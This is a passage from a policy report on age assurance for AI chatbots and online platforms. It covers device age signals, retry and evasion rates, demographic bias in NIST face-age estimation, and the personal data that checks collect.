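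A digital wallet can also store the result of an earlier age check for reuse with other services, and cryptography can hide the holder's identity from them. The stored proof is only as reliable as that check. If a vendor wrongly passed a 16-year-old, every service that accepts the proof will repeat the mistake until someone revokes the proof.

For limits of 13 and 16, schools hold more useful records than banks or licensing authorities. DigiChek's system takes a child's name, date of birth and place of birth from the school at enrolment. The Scheme concluded that checking minors' exact ages would require public authorities to give controlled access to more of their records.

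### Age ranges from Apple and Google

Apple and Google can pass an age range to any app that asks for it, at almost no cost to the developer. Apple warns in its developer documentation, *Declared Age Range*, that the data is declared by a user, parent or guardian and "may be confirmed" with a payment card, a government document or another method. An app can name up to three age limits and gets back a range, such as 13 to 14. The user can refuse to share it, except where the law requires sharing.

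Apple gives the app a label showing how it learned the age. k-ID, a vendor of age checks, treats "confirmed" ages as verified and ages declared by users or guardians as unverified. Until recently, Apple used different labels for ages checked with a card and ages checked with a government document. From iOS 26.5 both appear as "confirmed", so a developer can no longer treat the card as weaker evidence.

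Google's labels are less useful in most of the world. Google's *Understand age signals responses* sets out four tiers:

- Tier A: the user gave an age, which Google may or may not have confirmed.
- Tier B: a parent or guardian manages the age.
- Tier C: Google assessed the age from a card, an email address, a selfie, or a government or tax document.
- Tier D: Google checked a government document together with a selfie, or a digital identity.

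Google returns tiers C and D only where the law requires age verification, as in Texas. Elsewhere, it returns tier A both for an adult who has proved her age with a digital identity and for a 14-year-old who typed in a false birth date.

As with birth dates, an age range under 18 is fairly believable, but a self-declared range of 18 or over isn't. In Australia, Google lets parents share a child's age range through its Family Link controls, and eSafety urged social media platforms to accept such signals. These signals will help identify children whose parents have set up the controls, but a child with an unsupervised account and a false birth date still appears as an adult.

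Both companies have stricter arrangements in a few places. Apple's Texas rules apply to accounts created there from 4 June 2026. Adults must confirm their age to use certain features, under-18s must join a family group, and Apple always shares the user's age range with developers. The rules don't cover older accounts or people who use a chatbot through a phone's web browser, according to PPC Land's *Declared Age Range*. On Apple's developer forum, a July 2026 post in the thread *DeclaredAgeRange API not triggering in regulated regions (Brazil, Utah)* (2026) reported that the software still returned "not eligible" for a Texas user.

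Apple requires proof of adulthood to download apps rated 18+ in Australia, Brazil and Singapore, according to Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API for national state-level age assurance laws*. The check applies only to apps with that rating, and 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps had ratings that left them open to minors, according to research cited by PPC Land.

Apple's signal can also be out of date. To avoid revealing a birthday, Apple keeps returning the old age range until the anniversary of the original declaration. Someone who declares her age in March and turns 18 in April can still be listed as a minor for 11 months, unless she changes the setting herself. This error restricts adults but doesn't let minors through. Google updates its range within two to eight weeks of a birthday.

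| Source of the age | Who vouches for it | Does it begin as a declaration? | On a shared device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | Issuing authority, through the checking firm | No | The account stays verified, whoever uses it next |
| Bank login | Bank | No | A child needs the parent's bank login, but only once |
| Match with credit, electoral or phone records | Record holder | Partly: the user types in details and the record confirms them | Anyone who knows the details can pass |
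| Digital driving licence | Licensing authority | No | A child needs to unlock the phone and approve the request |
| Reusable proof in a wallet | Whoever did the first check | Depends on the first check | Usually depends on who can unlock the phone |
| Apple's age range | User or parent, sometimes confirmed by card or document | Usually | Describes whoever is signed in to iCloud |
| Google's age signal | User or parent, and in some places a check by Google | Usually | Describes the account holder |

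### Who is typing now

A genuine document proves that somebody is an adult. Connecting that proof to the person using the service is called binding. A selfie match does this only for the moment of the check. If a father verifies his age on the family tablet and his 12-year-old daughter opens the chatbot that evening, she is using a verified adult's account. Every method in the table has this gap.

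The gap could easily matter more than the errors in the check itself. Suppose 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults take a check with the Australian error rates. It lets in 2,950 minors and verifies about 872,000 adults. If one in 50 of those adults shares the account with a child, about 17,000 more minors have access, nearly six times as many as the check missed. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and a company would have to measure the real share, but the calculation shows why a better document checker may not help much.

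A company can repeat the check after a fixed time, when someone logs in from a new device, or when the account starts to look like a child's. A new selfie can confirm that the same person is present only if the company has kept the old selfie or a template of it, which puts more personal data at risk. A new age estimate needs no stored photo. It can't tell one adult from another, but excluding minors doesn't require that.

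Frequent checks also turn away more adults. With a 3.07% error rate and four checks a year, up to 12% of adults would fail at least once, though the true figure would be lower because the same people tend to fail repeatedly. Checks prompted by behaviour would bother fewer people, but they require the company to keep predicting ages after an account has passed verification. OpenAI stops doing this once an account is verified, so its system won't detect a child taking over the account.

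Re-checks help mainly when the adult doesn't know that a child is using the account. A parent who wants to share the account can pass the check and hand the device back to the child.

### Users the developer never sees

Some chatbots answer people who haven't signed in. The developer then has no stated age or account history and can't link the person to an earlier age check, though it can still request a device signal if the person is using an app. If guests get the adult version, a teenager can escape the restrictions on his account by signing out. So guests need a version at least as strict as the teenage one, with the adult version available after they sign in and pass an age check. That would inconvenience adults who dislike accounts, but most of them could complete both steps in a minute.

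Checking ages is harder when users reach a model through a programming interface. Suppose a small firm builds a homework helper on a large developer's model. Pupils type into the firm's app, and the firm's server sends the text to the developer. The developer knows who pays for the account, but thousands of users can share it, and the developer may not know whether a given message came from a pupil, a teacher or an automated test. The small firm may also sell to schools or other apps, which puts the developer another step away from the child.

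In this arrangement only the app can run an age check, and Apple's or Google's age range also goes to the app. The developer can require its customers by contract to check ages, and can ask them to send an age range and an anonymous user number with each message. An age range would let the model adjust its replies. But the developer has to trust the range the customer sends, and receiving it might give the developer legal knowledge that a user is a child.

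Without that information, the developer can still look for signs of age in the text, with the same limits as any prediction from text. The account belongs to the customer, so the developer can't move one child to a teenage version. It can refuse a request, tell the customer or cut off the whole app. Cutting off a homework helper would take it away from every pupil who uses it properly, so a developer will probably reserve that for apps that clearly target children with adult material.

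A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot use even these options, because the conversations take place on other people's computers. Any age check then depends on whoever runs the copy.

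## Combining checks and resisting evasion

Companies often combine age checks, using a stronger one to settle cases that a weaker one leaves in doubt. ChatGPT does this when a user appeals its age prediction. The technical name is successive validation, and regulators also call it a waterfall. Adding the second check can lower or raise the number of missed minors, depending on who takes it.

### Who takes the second check

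Suppose that a prediction system misses 10% of minors and wrongly restricts 5% of adults, as in the invented example. Suppose also that a selfie check passes 20% of minors and refuses 30% of adults, which allows for a challenge age of 25, and that the two checks' errors are unrelated.

If users have to pass both the age prediction and the selfie check, 2% of minors get through, but the company wrongly restricts 33.5% of adults. If passing either check is enough, and everyone who fails the prediction tries the selfie, 28% of minors get through and 1.5% of adults stay restricted. So a second check lets fewer minors through if people who passed the first one have to take it, but more if people who failed the first one can use it to get in.

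Most waterfalls work in the second way. The Age Check Certification Scheme described a typical one in its volume on successive validation for the Australian trial. A service starts with signals it already has, such as the age of an email address. If these are inconclusive, or put the user close to the age limit, it asks for a face scan. If the scan is also inconclusive, it asks for a document. Anyone who clearly passes one step skips the rest.

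A sequence like this always misses at least as many minors as its strictest step would miss alone. Ondato's face algorithm, the middle one in NIST's results, passed 7.8% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. If the rest went on to a document check that missed 2.95% of minors, as in the Australian trial, about 10.5% would get through in total, compared with 2.95% if everyone went straight to the document check. The advantage of the sequence is that most adults over 25 never have to show a document.

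Nobody has published how often a full sequence of checks misses minors. The Scheme judged successive validation "operationally effective" based on vendors' documents and interviews with vendors. It tested the individual checks elsewhere in the trial but acknowledged that it never ran a full sequence. Eight vendors demonstrated products that could fall back from one method to another.

Even a good test of those products would not show how strict they are in use, because the service that buys one decides which results count as borderline and whether to require a document. The Scheme listed easier sign-up among the business goals that shape these choices.

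### What repeated tries do

An appeal is a second check for people who failed the first. In the invented example, the service has 100,000 users under 18, and its prediction system misses 10,000 of them and flags 90,000. Suppose half of the flagged minors appeal by taking a selfie, and 20% of those pass. That returns 9,000 minors to the adult version, so 19,000 are now in it. Appeals have therefore raised the share of missed minors from 10% to 19%.

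That assumes one selfie each. If the service allows five tries, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, a minor fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The other 67% pass, which returns about 30,000 minors to the adult version. Together with the 10,000 whom the prediction missed, about 40% of minors get through, or about 50% if the service allows ten tries.

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent, because the same software is assessing the same face. NIST's tests on one man's daily photos showed that the software can err in the same direction every time.

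Suppose that 10% of the minors who appeal always pass, 60% never do, and the other 30% are borderline and pass one time in three. The average pass rate for a single try is still 20%, but further tries now help only the borderline group. The table compares this mixture with the two extremes.

| Selfie tries allowed | Minors who get through if every try is independent | Minors who get through in the mixed case | Minors who get through if the result never changes |
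|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 50% | 28% | 19% |

Independent tries give the highest figure whatever the mixture, so 40% is the worst case for five tries, provided each minor's chance of passing stays the same from one try to the next. A minor may improve that chance by adjusting their inputs step by step and watching how the system responds, which the Scheme calls a "hill-climb" attack.

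Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in its March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms let users repeat an age check ten or more times, though vendors generally recommend no more than five attempts. Some also let users repeat the same weak method each time the platform had new reason to suspect they were under 16.

eSafety illustrated this with a 15-year-old called Jo, who passes a face scan as over 16. Jo's father reports the account, and the platform finds the report plausible and asks for another age check. Jo chooses the face scan again, knowing that it worked last time. The second scan gives the platform hardly any new evidence, because the results of repeated tries are correlated. At that point eSafety wants a stronger method, such as a bank or identity check. It did not name the platforms or estimate how many children got through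 this way, though it noted that some platforms had since introduced reasonable caps.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined 32 services in Britain and found that on some of them, users who dispute a result can only retry the same method. Only six gave Ofcom any figures on successful appeals.

Regulators need to know the share of children who eventually pass an age check, which can be much higher than the share of scans that go wrong. *Most under-16s still use banned social media platforms six months in* (2026), a survey by the Australian data company Pureprofile, found that about one in three under-16s had taken a face scan, and half of those had passed as over 16. If every child had five independent tries, an error rate of 13% per scan would be enough to produce that result, so a vendor could accurately report a 13% error rate even though half the children eventually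 passed. The survey results are self-reported, and 16 is a hard age limit to enforce from a face.

### How many children evade checks

Survey estimates of how common evasion is vary widely. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17, commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In it, 39% said they had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. DSIT's policy paper *Growing up in the online world* (2026) cites another survey in which the figure was 32%. Ofcom found only 5%, though 16% thought they could do it, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*.

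The figures probably differ mostly because the surveys counted different things. BMG Research included tick boxes and birth-date forms, which a child can get past by lying once. Ofcom's sample included children as young as 8, and Ofcom warned that children may under-report evasion. None of the three figures measures how many children get past a face scan or a document check. In BMG Research's survey, 60% of the successful evaders had come across at least one of these stronger checks, but they may have got past only the tick boxes.

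### The main ways round a check

Children most often pose as old enough to use a service by giving a false birth date. In BMG Research's survey, 45% of the children who had posed as old enough had used this method. A child removed from a service can also give a false birth date to open a new account.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) provides the best evidence on how children keep accounts under a real ban. It surveyed Australian children about three months after the under-16 law took effect. The table gives the reasons chosen by the 357 children aged 10 to 15 who still had an account on a restricted platform. They could choose more than one reason.

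| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
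| They used a VPN to hide their location | 7.4% |

Half of these children didn't have to evade anything. eSafety suggested that the harder methods were less common because children had little need for them. If so, the figures in the lower rows will probably rise once platforms start checking everyone, and today's figures are not a reliable forecast of how a company's own users would respond to a strict check.

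A child can pass a working age check by using another person's face or document. An adult who takes the selfie for a child is a live person of the right age, so they pass both liveness detection and age estimation. Matching the selfie to a document doesn't help if a parent is willing to complete the whole check. In BMG Research's survey, 11% of the children who had posed as someone older had used a parent's or relative's identification, and 5% had used someone else's. Together, they made up at most about 4% of all the children surveyed. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Most Australian teens admit the social media ban isn't working* that Australian teenagers have tried the same thing.

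Borrowing an account is even simpler. In eSafety's survey, 81.5% of children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, but only 42.1% had their own account on one. The others who had used one did so through someone else's account or without signing in.

**Synthetic or replayed images** include photos or videos of another person, and faces altered or generated by software. In BMG Research's survey, 6% of the children who had posed as someone older said they had used altered images or a disguise. Liveness detection is the main defence, but nearly all the passive systems in the American tests missed too many attacks. Even Paravision's system, which missed 1.7% of attacks, would let an attacker through about 16% of the time if a service allowed ten independent tries.

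These tests also cover only objects that someone holds up to a camera or wears in front of it. To detect a fake image fed directly into the software, a service has to check whether the image came from a real camera. The Age Assurance Technology Trial judged the products in Australia generally secure but not infallible, and it did not report how often attacks succeeded. Ofcom found that some British services had not used liveness detection, which leaves them open to the simplest attacks.

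**Masking a location** makes a user appear to be in a country where the service doesn't check ages. People usually do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer elsewhere. About 10% of all the children in BMG Research's survey had used settings or tools that change their apparent location to get round a check.

Daily use of VPN apps in the UK roughly doubled, to about 1.5 million people, after the new checks began in July 2025, then fell to 900,000 by November. Nobody knows how many of these users were children and how many were adults who didn't want to show ID to a pornography site. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, found that most children who use VPNs do so to protect their data, and that only 16% had used one to reach restricted adult content.

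**Moving to a service with no check** is harder for any one company to see. In BMG Research's survey, 53% of children had chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check, because it had none (37%) or because its check was easy to pass (34%). According to Ofcom, almost half of the pornography services that British children visit have no age check, and many sites that introduced one lost a lot of traffic while some without one grew.

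The Australian evidence is weaker. The share of children using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8% after the law took effect, but eSafety cautioned that this could be normal fluctuation. It found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots.

A chatbot company that introduces a strict age check will see fewer minors among its users whether those minors have stopped using chatbots or moved to a competitor with fewer safeguards. The company can't tell which happened from its own error rates. Finding out requires a survey of children or data from their devices.

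### Defences and what they cost

Appeals let minors back in, so the choice of method and the number of tries allowed matter a great deal. The next table continues the invented example of 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, in which the prediction system wrongly restricts 45,000 of the adults. All of those adults appeal, as do half of the flagged minors. The selfie check refuses 30% of the adults, while the document check wrongly passes 3% of minors and refuses 3% of adults. Figures are rounded to the nearest hundred.

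| Appeal offered | Minors in the adult version | Adults still restricted | Adults who must show a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| One selfie | 19,000 | 13,500 | 0 |
| Five selfies, if tries are independent | 40,300 | 100 | 0 |
| One selfie, then a document | 20,100 | 400 | 13,500 |
| Document only | 11,400 | 1,400 | 45,000 |

The figure of 100 adults in the third row is unrealistically low, because a 19-year-old whom the software takes for 17 will usually fail all five times. Allowing one selfie and then a document lets nearly all the adults back in, but it also lets in about 1,100 more minors than a single selfie does. Asking for a document immediately keeps out almost 9,000 of the minors who would otherwise get back in, but more than three times as many adults have to hand one over.

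**Attempt caps** cause honest adults little inconvenience if the service then offers them another method. If bad photos made the check fail at random one time in ten, 1% of adults would fail twice in a row and one in 100,000 would fail five times in a row. Adults whose age the software always underestimates need a different kind of check however many attempts they get.

A cap on tries also has to be tied to an account, a device or a person. If the service counts tries by account, a child can reset the count by opening a new one. Counting by device can lock out a parent or older sister who shares the family tablet. The service could recognise the person's face instead, but it would have to keep a biometric template of everyone who fails, including children.

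Vendors in the Australian trial also reported hiding the reason for a failed check so that users can't learn how to pass the next one. The Age Check Certification Scheme noted in the same volume that users benefit from being told why they have to provide more information. These aims conflict because an adult who sees only "check failed" doesn't know whether to turn on a light or look for a passport. A service could give everyone the same advice on lighting and camera position without revealing the estimated age.

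**Blocks on re-registration** stop someone who has given an age below the limit from immediately giving an older one. eSafety found that some platforms' blocks lasted only hours, so a child could sign up the next day with a new birth date. A longer block is easy to run, but it also stops adults who mistyped the year or share a device with a child, so they need a way to prove their age. A less strict block would start any new account on that device in the teenage version.

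Moving to a stronger age check works best when new evidence triggers it, such as a parent's report or an account that starts to look like a child's. Biometric Update's *Australia clarifies online age check expectations with regulatory guidance* reported that the regulator wants layered checks, with a buffer around the age limit and a way for people to challenge mistakes. The regulator also says verifying every user may be unreasonable if existing data can reliably show their age. Evidence-triggered checks burden adults who are wrongly flagged as minors, and a malicious report could force someone to produce a document unnecessarily.

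Checking users again after they have passed an age check catches some of the minors the first check missed. A second check that uses the same method mostly repeats the first result, so it should use different evidence. Some platforms weren't confident in their own age predictions, so they logged out all their Australian users and required an outside firm's age check before they could return. Every minor who got in by lying about a birth date then has to take the check, but so does every adult.

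Children's answers give some idea of which defences deter them. In BMG Research's survey, 44% of those who had got round a check said that harder or more accurate checks would make them less likely to do it again. Almost as many chose a permanent account ban (40%) or a message to their parents (39%), while 28% chose regular re-checks and 12% said nothing would stop them. A permanent ban is a harsh penalty if the check was wrong, and telling parents requires knowing who they are, which usually means collecting more data about the family.

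Defences against location masking are the least developed. The UK government decided in July 2026 not to ban VPNs or put an age limit on them, after DSIT heard that age checks on VPNs would harm adults' privacy and push children towards riskier providers. The government will expect services to prevent, detect and respond to evasion, and has asked Ofcom to research how, while acknowledging that detecting VPN use is technically difficult. Treating every VPN user as a possible child would inconvenience the many adults who use VPNs for work or privacy. A chatbot company can avoid most of the problem by applying the same age check in every country, since users then gain nothing by appearing to be somewhere else.

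## Finding the people the checks get wrong most often

Most of the error rates given so far are averages. A face check that passes 5% of all 17-year-olds might pass almost none in one group and 20% in another. A tester has to measure each group separately to find out.

### Comparing people of the same age

Comparing groups fairly requires the same pass mark and people of the same true age, because pass rates climb steeply with age. Innovatrics, a Slovak vendor, submitted an algorithm to NIST's face benchmark in June 2025. At a challenge age of 25, it passed 22% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa and 4% of 17-year-old girls born in South Asia. It also passed 4% of 14-year-old girls born in West Africa, so comparing them with the 17-year-olds born in South Asia would hide the difference.

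Hanaoka and colleagues made this comparison for both sexes and six regions of birth, using the photos from immigration offices. The Innovatrics algorithm passed an average of 4.8% of 17-year-olds, the eighth-lowest rate of the 33 algorithms, but it passed 17% of the girls born in East Africa and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The table gives its results for all 12 groups and the share of 30-year-olds it would send to another check.

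| Region of birth | Girls of 17 passed | Boys of 17 passed | Women of 30 needing another check | Men of 30 needing another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 22% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| East Africa | 17% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| South Asia | 4% | 1% | 11% | 3% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| East Asia | 1% | 0.4% | 13% | 8% |
| South East Asia | 1% | 0.3% | 15% | 10% |

The margin of error on the two highest figures for girls is about four percentage points. Every group had at least 316 photos of 17-year-olds, so the true rate where the measured rate was 0% could be as high as 1%.

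The two errors mostly affect different people. The software tends to overestimate the ages of girls born in West Africa, so more than a fifth of the 17-year-olds would get the adult product. Women born in the same region benefit, because few of them have to show a document at 30. Girls born in South East Asia are well protected, but about one in seven 30-year-old women born there has to prove her age another way, despite being five years over the pass mark. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the algorithm did well on both measures for men and boys born in East Africa.

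Poor photos widen the gaps between groups. On webcam pictures from border crossings, the same algorithm passed 18% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa, up from 2% on better photos, while the share for boys born in Eastern Europe rose only to 0.3%. Among 30-year-old women born in East Asia, the share needing another check rose from 13% to 33%. A company that tests its check only on well-lit portraits will probably underestimate how unequal the results are for people using cheap phones in dim rooms.

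### Measuring the gap with one number

Hanaoka and colleagues summarise these differences with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If *x* is the pass rate in each of *M* groups and *μ* is the average of those rates, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / [2*M*(*M* − 1)*μ*]

G is the average difference in error rate between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average rate. With two groups at 2% and 6%, the difference is 4 points and the average is 4%, so G is 4/8, or 0.5. G is 0 when every group has the same rate and 1 when all the errors fall on one group.

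| Algorithm | Average, age 17 | Highest group | Lowest group | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 1.9% | Girls, West Africa: 7% | Boys, Eastern Europe and East Africa: 0% | 0.55 |
| Innovatrics (001) | 4.8% | Girls, West Africa: 22% | Boys, Eastern Europe: 0% | 0.71 |
| Dermalog (002) | 15.2% | Girls, Eastern Europe: 31% | Boys, West Africa: 5% | 0.39 |
| Neurotechnology (000) | 35.3% | Boys, West Africa: 84% | Boys, Eastern Europe: 6% | 0.41 |
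| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 52.2% | Boys, South Asia: 68% | Boys, East Asia: 34% | 0.13 |

The Gini figure is misleading on its own. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm has the lowest Gini figure because it is bad for everyone, and its best-served group does far worse than Idemia's worst-served group. I think the rate in the worst-served group is more useful to a service choosing between algorithms, because no group that NIST measured has a worse one.

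The group that the checks get wrong most often also differs between algorithms. Girls generally pass more often than boys, but Neurotechnology's algorithm did worst on boys born in West Africa, and Dermalog's did worst on girls born in Eastern Europe. Hanaoka and colleagues expected this kind of variation. Models tend to do worse on people who are rare in their training photos, and each developer trains on its own collection.

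Neurotechnology's next version passed only 10% of the boys born in West Africa, down from 84%, but it passed 37% of those born in East Asia, about the same as before. A tester therefore has to repeat the whole comparison for each new version, because the average can improve when errors fall in one group but not in another.

### Why NIST uses region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which the immigration files don't record. They chose 34 countries where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ethnicity, and combined them into regions to get enough photos for each group. They left out countries such as Britain, France and the United States, where many people have ancestors from other continents.

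They also decided not to sort people by skin tone. Dermatologists designed the usual scale, Fitzpatrick skin type, to describe how skin reacts to the sun. Reading it from a photo is unreliable because the colours depend on the lighting and camera. A neural network can also respond to cheekbones, jaws or noses, so skin tone alone would miss some of the reasons the estimates differ.

The resulting groups are broad. West Africa combines Nigeria's Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo with people from seven other countries, and no group covers Latin America, the Middle East or the Indigenous peoples of Australia. A girl born in London to Nigerian parents isn't in the data either. If the errors come from facial features, the checks will probably make similar errors with her, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

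### What newer algorithms changed

Algorithms submitted to NIST in 2026 have reduced the average error for some poorly served groups. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported in February that ROC's latest algorithm had the lowest mean absolute error yet for women born in South Asia, at 2.5 years. In May, according to Biometric Update, Innovatrics reduced its error for men and women born in East Africa to below 3.5 years with a newer algorithm, and Cognitec reduced its error for women born there.

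These are reductions in average error, so they don't show that fewer girls born in East Africa get through. A buyer should ask for the pass rates. NIST's *innovatrics 003*, the report card for the newer algorithm, assesses accuracy by age, sex, race and region of birth.

In the May results, Entrust's algorithm also wrongly restricted 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. This difference would make sense if the software tends to estimate women as older than men of the same age, in which case it would also let more girls than boys through.

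### Whether a higher challenge age removes the bias

A service could raise the pass mark until even the worst-served group is well protected. Raising it from 25 to 28, for example, can't let more minors through in any group, since everyone with an estimated age of 28 or more also passes at 25. With the Innovatrics algorithm, this change reduced the average share of 17-year-olds who passed from 4.8% to 0.9%. For ages 14 to 17 together, the share fell from 2.4% to 0.4% for girls and from 0.5% to 0.1% for boys, so girls were still about four times as likely to pass.

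Hanaoka and colleagues tabulated pass rates by region only for a pass mark of 25, but they gave a rule of thumb for estimating the rates at other marks. Adding the same number of years to the true age and the pass mark leaves the pass rate roughly unchanged, so 17-year-olds facing a mark of 28 should pass about as often as 14-year-olds facing 25. For the Innovatrics algorithm, this gives an average pass rate of 0.7%, close to the measured 0.9%. By the same rule, about 4% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa and 2% of those born in East Africa would still pass at 28, but almost no boys born in Eastern Europe would.

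The higher mark would therefore make the bias much less harmful, shrinking the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 22 points to about 4. But it wouldn't remove the bias. If all 12 groups were the same size, the girls born in Africa would make up roughly three quarters of the missed 17-year-olds, up from two thirds at a mark of 25.

The share of adults sent to another check rises from 12.1% to 19.7%, weighting each age from 18 to 71 equally. The rule of thumb is less certain here, but it suggests that the share would rise from 15% to about 38% for 30-year-old women born in South East Asia, and from 2% to about 9% for men born in West Africa. The increase in percentage points is largest for people who were already sent to another check most often.

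Some of these adults have no document to show. This example uses the usual 100,000 minors, spread evenly over ages 14 to 17, and 900,000 adults with NIST's even spread of ages. It assumes that 5% of the adults sent to another check have no usable document. The 5% figure is invented.

| Innovatrics (001) | Challenge age 25 | Challenge age 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors who pass the face check | 2,300 | 400 |
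| Adults sent to a document check | 108,900 | 177,300 |
| Adults with no document to show | 5,400 | 8,900 |

Raising the mark keeps out 1,900 more minors but also about 3,400 more adults, who can't get in by trying again. On a real chatbot, both adult figures would probably be higher, because its users are younger.

A service could instead require a higher estimated age only for the groups whose ages the software overestimates. It would then have to ask or guess each user's sex and ethnic background and treat people differently because of it, which is hard to defend and may be unlawful. Retraining the model on more photos of the people it misjudges avoids this, but only the vendor can do it.

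### Adults without documents

Tests of document checks usually leave out people who have no document. For example, everyone in Fatima and colleagues' study of commercial products had an identity card to photograph. The resulting error rates exclude adults without one, so a vendor can lower its error rate without helping them.

A second way to prove age helps only if it works for people the first one misses. Suppose that 5% of adults have no identity document and 5% have no bank account that can confirm their age. If the two were unrelated, only 0.25% would lack both, but if they were the same people, the bank check would help nobody. The overlap is probably somewhere in between, since a 19-year-old who has never needed a licence is also less likely to have a credit record. Young adults also nearly always fail the face check when the challenge age is 25. The Innovatrics algorithm, for example,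 passed about 1% of 19-year-old men born in South East Asia.

Accepting expired documents would help some of these people. A person's birth date doesn't change, so an expired passport proves age as well as a current one, as long as the photo still looks enough like the owner to pass the selfie match.

The selfie match also makes more errors for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that face recognition wrongly matches two different people at rates that vary by age, sex and race, even with excellent photos, mainly because some faces are anatomically similar. Hanaoka and colleagues noted that, for many algorithms, these false matches are more common among people born in West Africa and China. A teenager from one of these groups may therefore find it easier to pass with a borrowed licence. Hanaoka and colleagues also linked the opposite error, rejecting the licence's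 true owner, to difficulties in photographing some skin tones. An adult whose age the face estimate got wrong can then fail to match her own licence.

### Disability and Indigenous users

NIST divides its age-estimation results by age, sex and region of birth, so there is no comparable figure for disabled people. Some failures are still easy to foresee. A condition that affects growth or the shape of the face can make an adult look much younger than people of the same age in the training photos, and a liveness check that requires users to blink or turn their heads will reject someone who can't. NIST does measure how age estimates change as the head turns, which matters for people who can't face a camera directly, but that test uses videos of only 29 people.

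In the Australian trial, the Age Check Certification Scheme found that face estimation generally performed well across diverse groups, but that some systems were less accurate for older adults, for users who weren't Caucasian, and for female-presenting people near the age limits. The lower accuracy for older adults hardly matters when the limit is 18, since software that takes a 65-year-old for 50 still passes her. Errors matter most near the limits, where they can change whether someone passes.

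The Scheme also found that training data under-represented Indigenous people, particularly First Nations Peoples, and called this a continuing challenge. Vendors acknowledged the gap and promised fairness audits and more diverse data. Testing whether they have closed it will be difficult, because a general sample contains few people from a small group. If 5% of 1,250 participants were Indigenous (again an invented share) and spread evenly across six ages, there would be about 10 at each age. Even if none of the ten 17-year-olds passed, the true pass rate could be as high as a quarter. Detecting a 5% error rate with any confidence would require recruiting hundreds of Indigenous teenagers, with their communities' agreement.

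### Adults who seem like teenagers online

Age inference has no published equivalent of NIST's tables, so identifying the groups it gets wrong takes some guesswork. In the earlier invented example, questions about school exercises and silence during school hours were signs of a minor. A teacher who prepares lessons with a chatbot in the evening shows both signs, and a parent helping with homework or an adult who has gone back to school to finish a qualification might too.

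An adult writing in a second language may use short, simple sentences that a model associates with children. Zaman and Garimella's results make this mistake plausible, since their model drew similar inferences about people who wrote fluent English. Some adults with learning disabilities may also write in simple language, and a system that moves them into a teenage version would treat them as children because of their disability.

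A company can test age inference the same way it tests face checks. Among adults of one age, say 22, it would compare how often it flags students and workers, or native speakers and people writing in a second language, at the threshold it uses in practice. It would need to do the same with 16-year-olds whose ages it had confirmed, because it might miss some who write formally.

Counting successful appeals is an easier way to start. If 4% of adults writing in one language overturn a flag, compared with 1% in another, the company has a good reason to investigate. But this count leaves out adults who can't prove their age. A group whose members often lack identity documents could therefore have the most wrongly restricted adults but the fewest successful appeals. To find them, the company would have to contact flagged users who never appealed.

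## Limiting the personal data the checks collect

An adult whom a system flags by mistake usually has to give a selfie or an identity document to a firm she has never dealt with. Adults who are never flagged also lose some privacy, because the system has to assess everyone to find the minors. In the invented example with 1,000,000 accounts, it analyses nine adults for every minor if 10% of users are minors, and 49 if 2% are. Whether this loss of privacy is acceptable depends on what data each method collects, who holds it and for how long.

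### What each method collects

Age inference needs the least new information. ChatGPT's users have already sent OpenAI their messages, and the prediction system reuses the topics, hours of use and account age to estimate a user's age. But it also creates a label that marks an account as probably a child's. OpenAI shows no ads on those accounts, which protects users in that respect, but a leaked list of probable children would still be useful to people who want to contact them. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that smaller chatbot firms might be tempted to use data from age checks to target advertising.

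An adult who doesn't want OpenAI to predict her age can email an objection. If her account is eligible, she can instead verify her age by submitting a selfie or a photo of an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days of the check. Users may cover the ID number before photographing the document. OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. For an adult, a yes-or-no answer would be enough, but OpenAI can use a minor's birth date to determine when to move the account to the adult version.

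Claude is open only to adults, so its age check can return just a pass or a fail. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a check by Yoti in which the user chooses a selfie, a photo of a document or an "over 18" proof already stored in Yoti's app. Yoti deletes the data as soon as it has checked the age, and Anthropic receives only that result.

Anthropic also runs a separate identity check to control access to certain capabilities and prevent abuse. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the identity document and selfie for as long as Anthropic decides, and Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. The help page gives no deletion period, and CyberInsider reported that the privacy policy Anthropic announced for July 2026 doesn't either. Anthropic lists being under 18 among the reasons it may ban someone after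 this check, so it can also serve as an age check, though it collects far more personal data than Yoti's.

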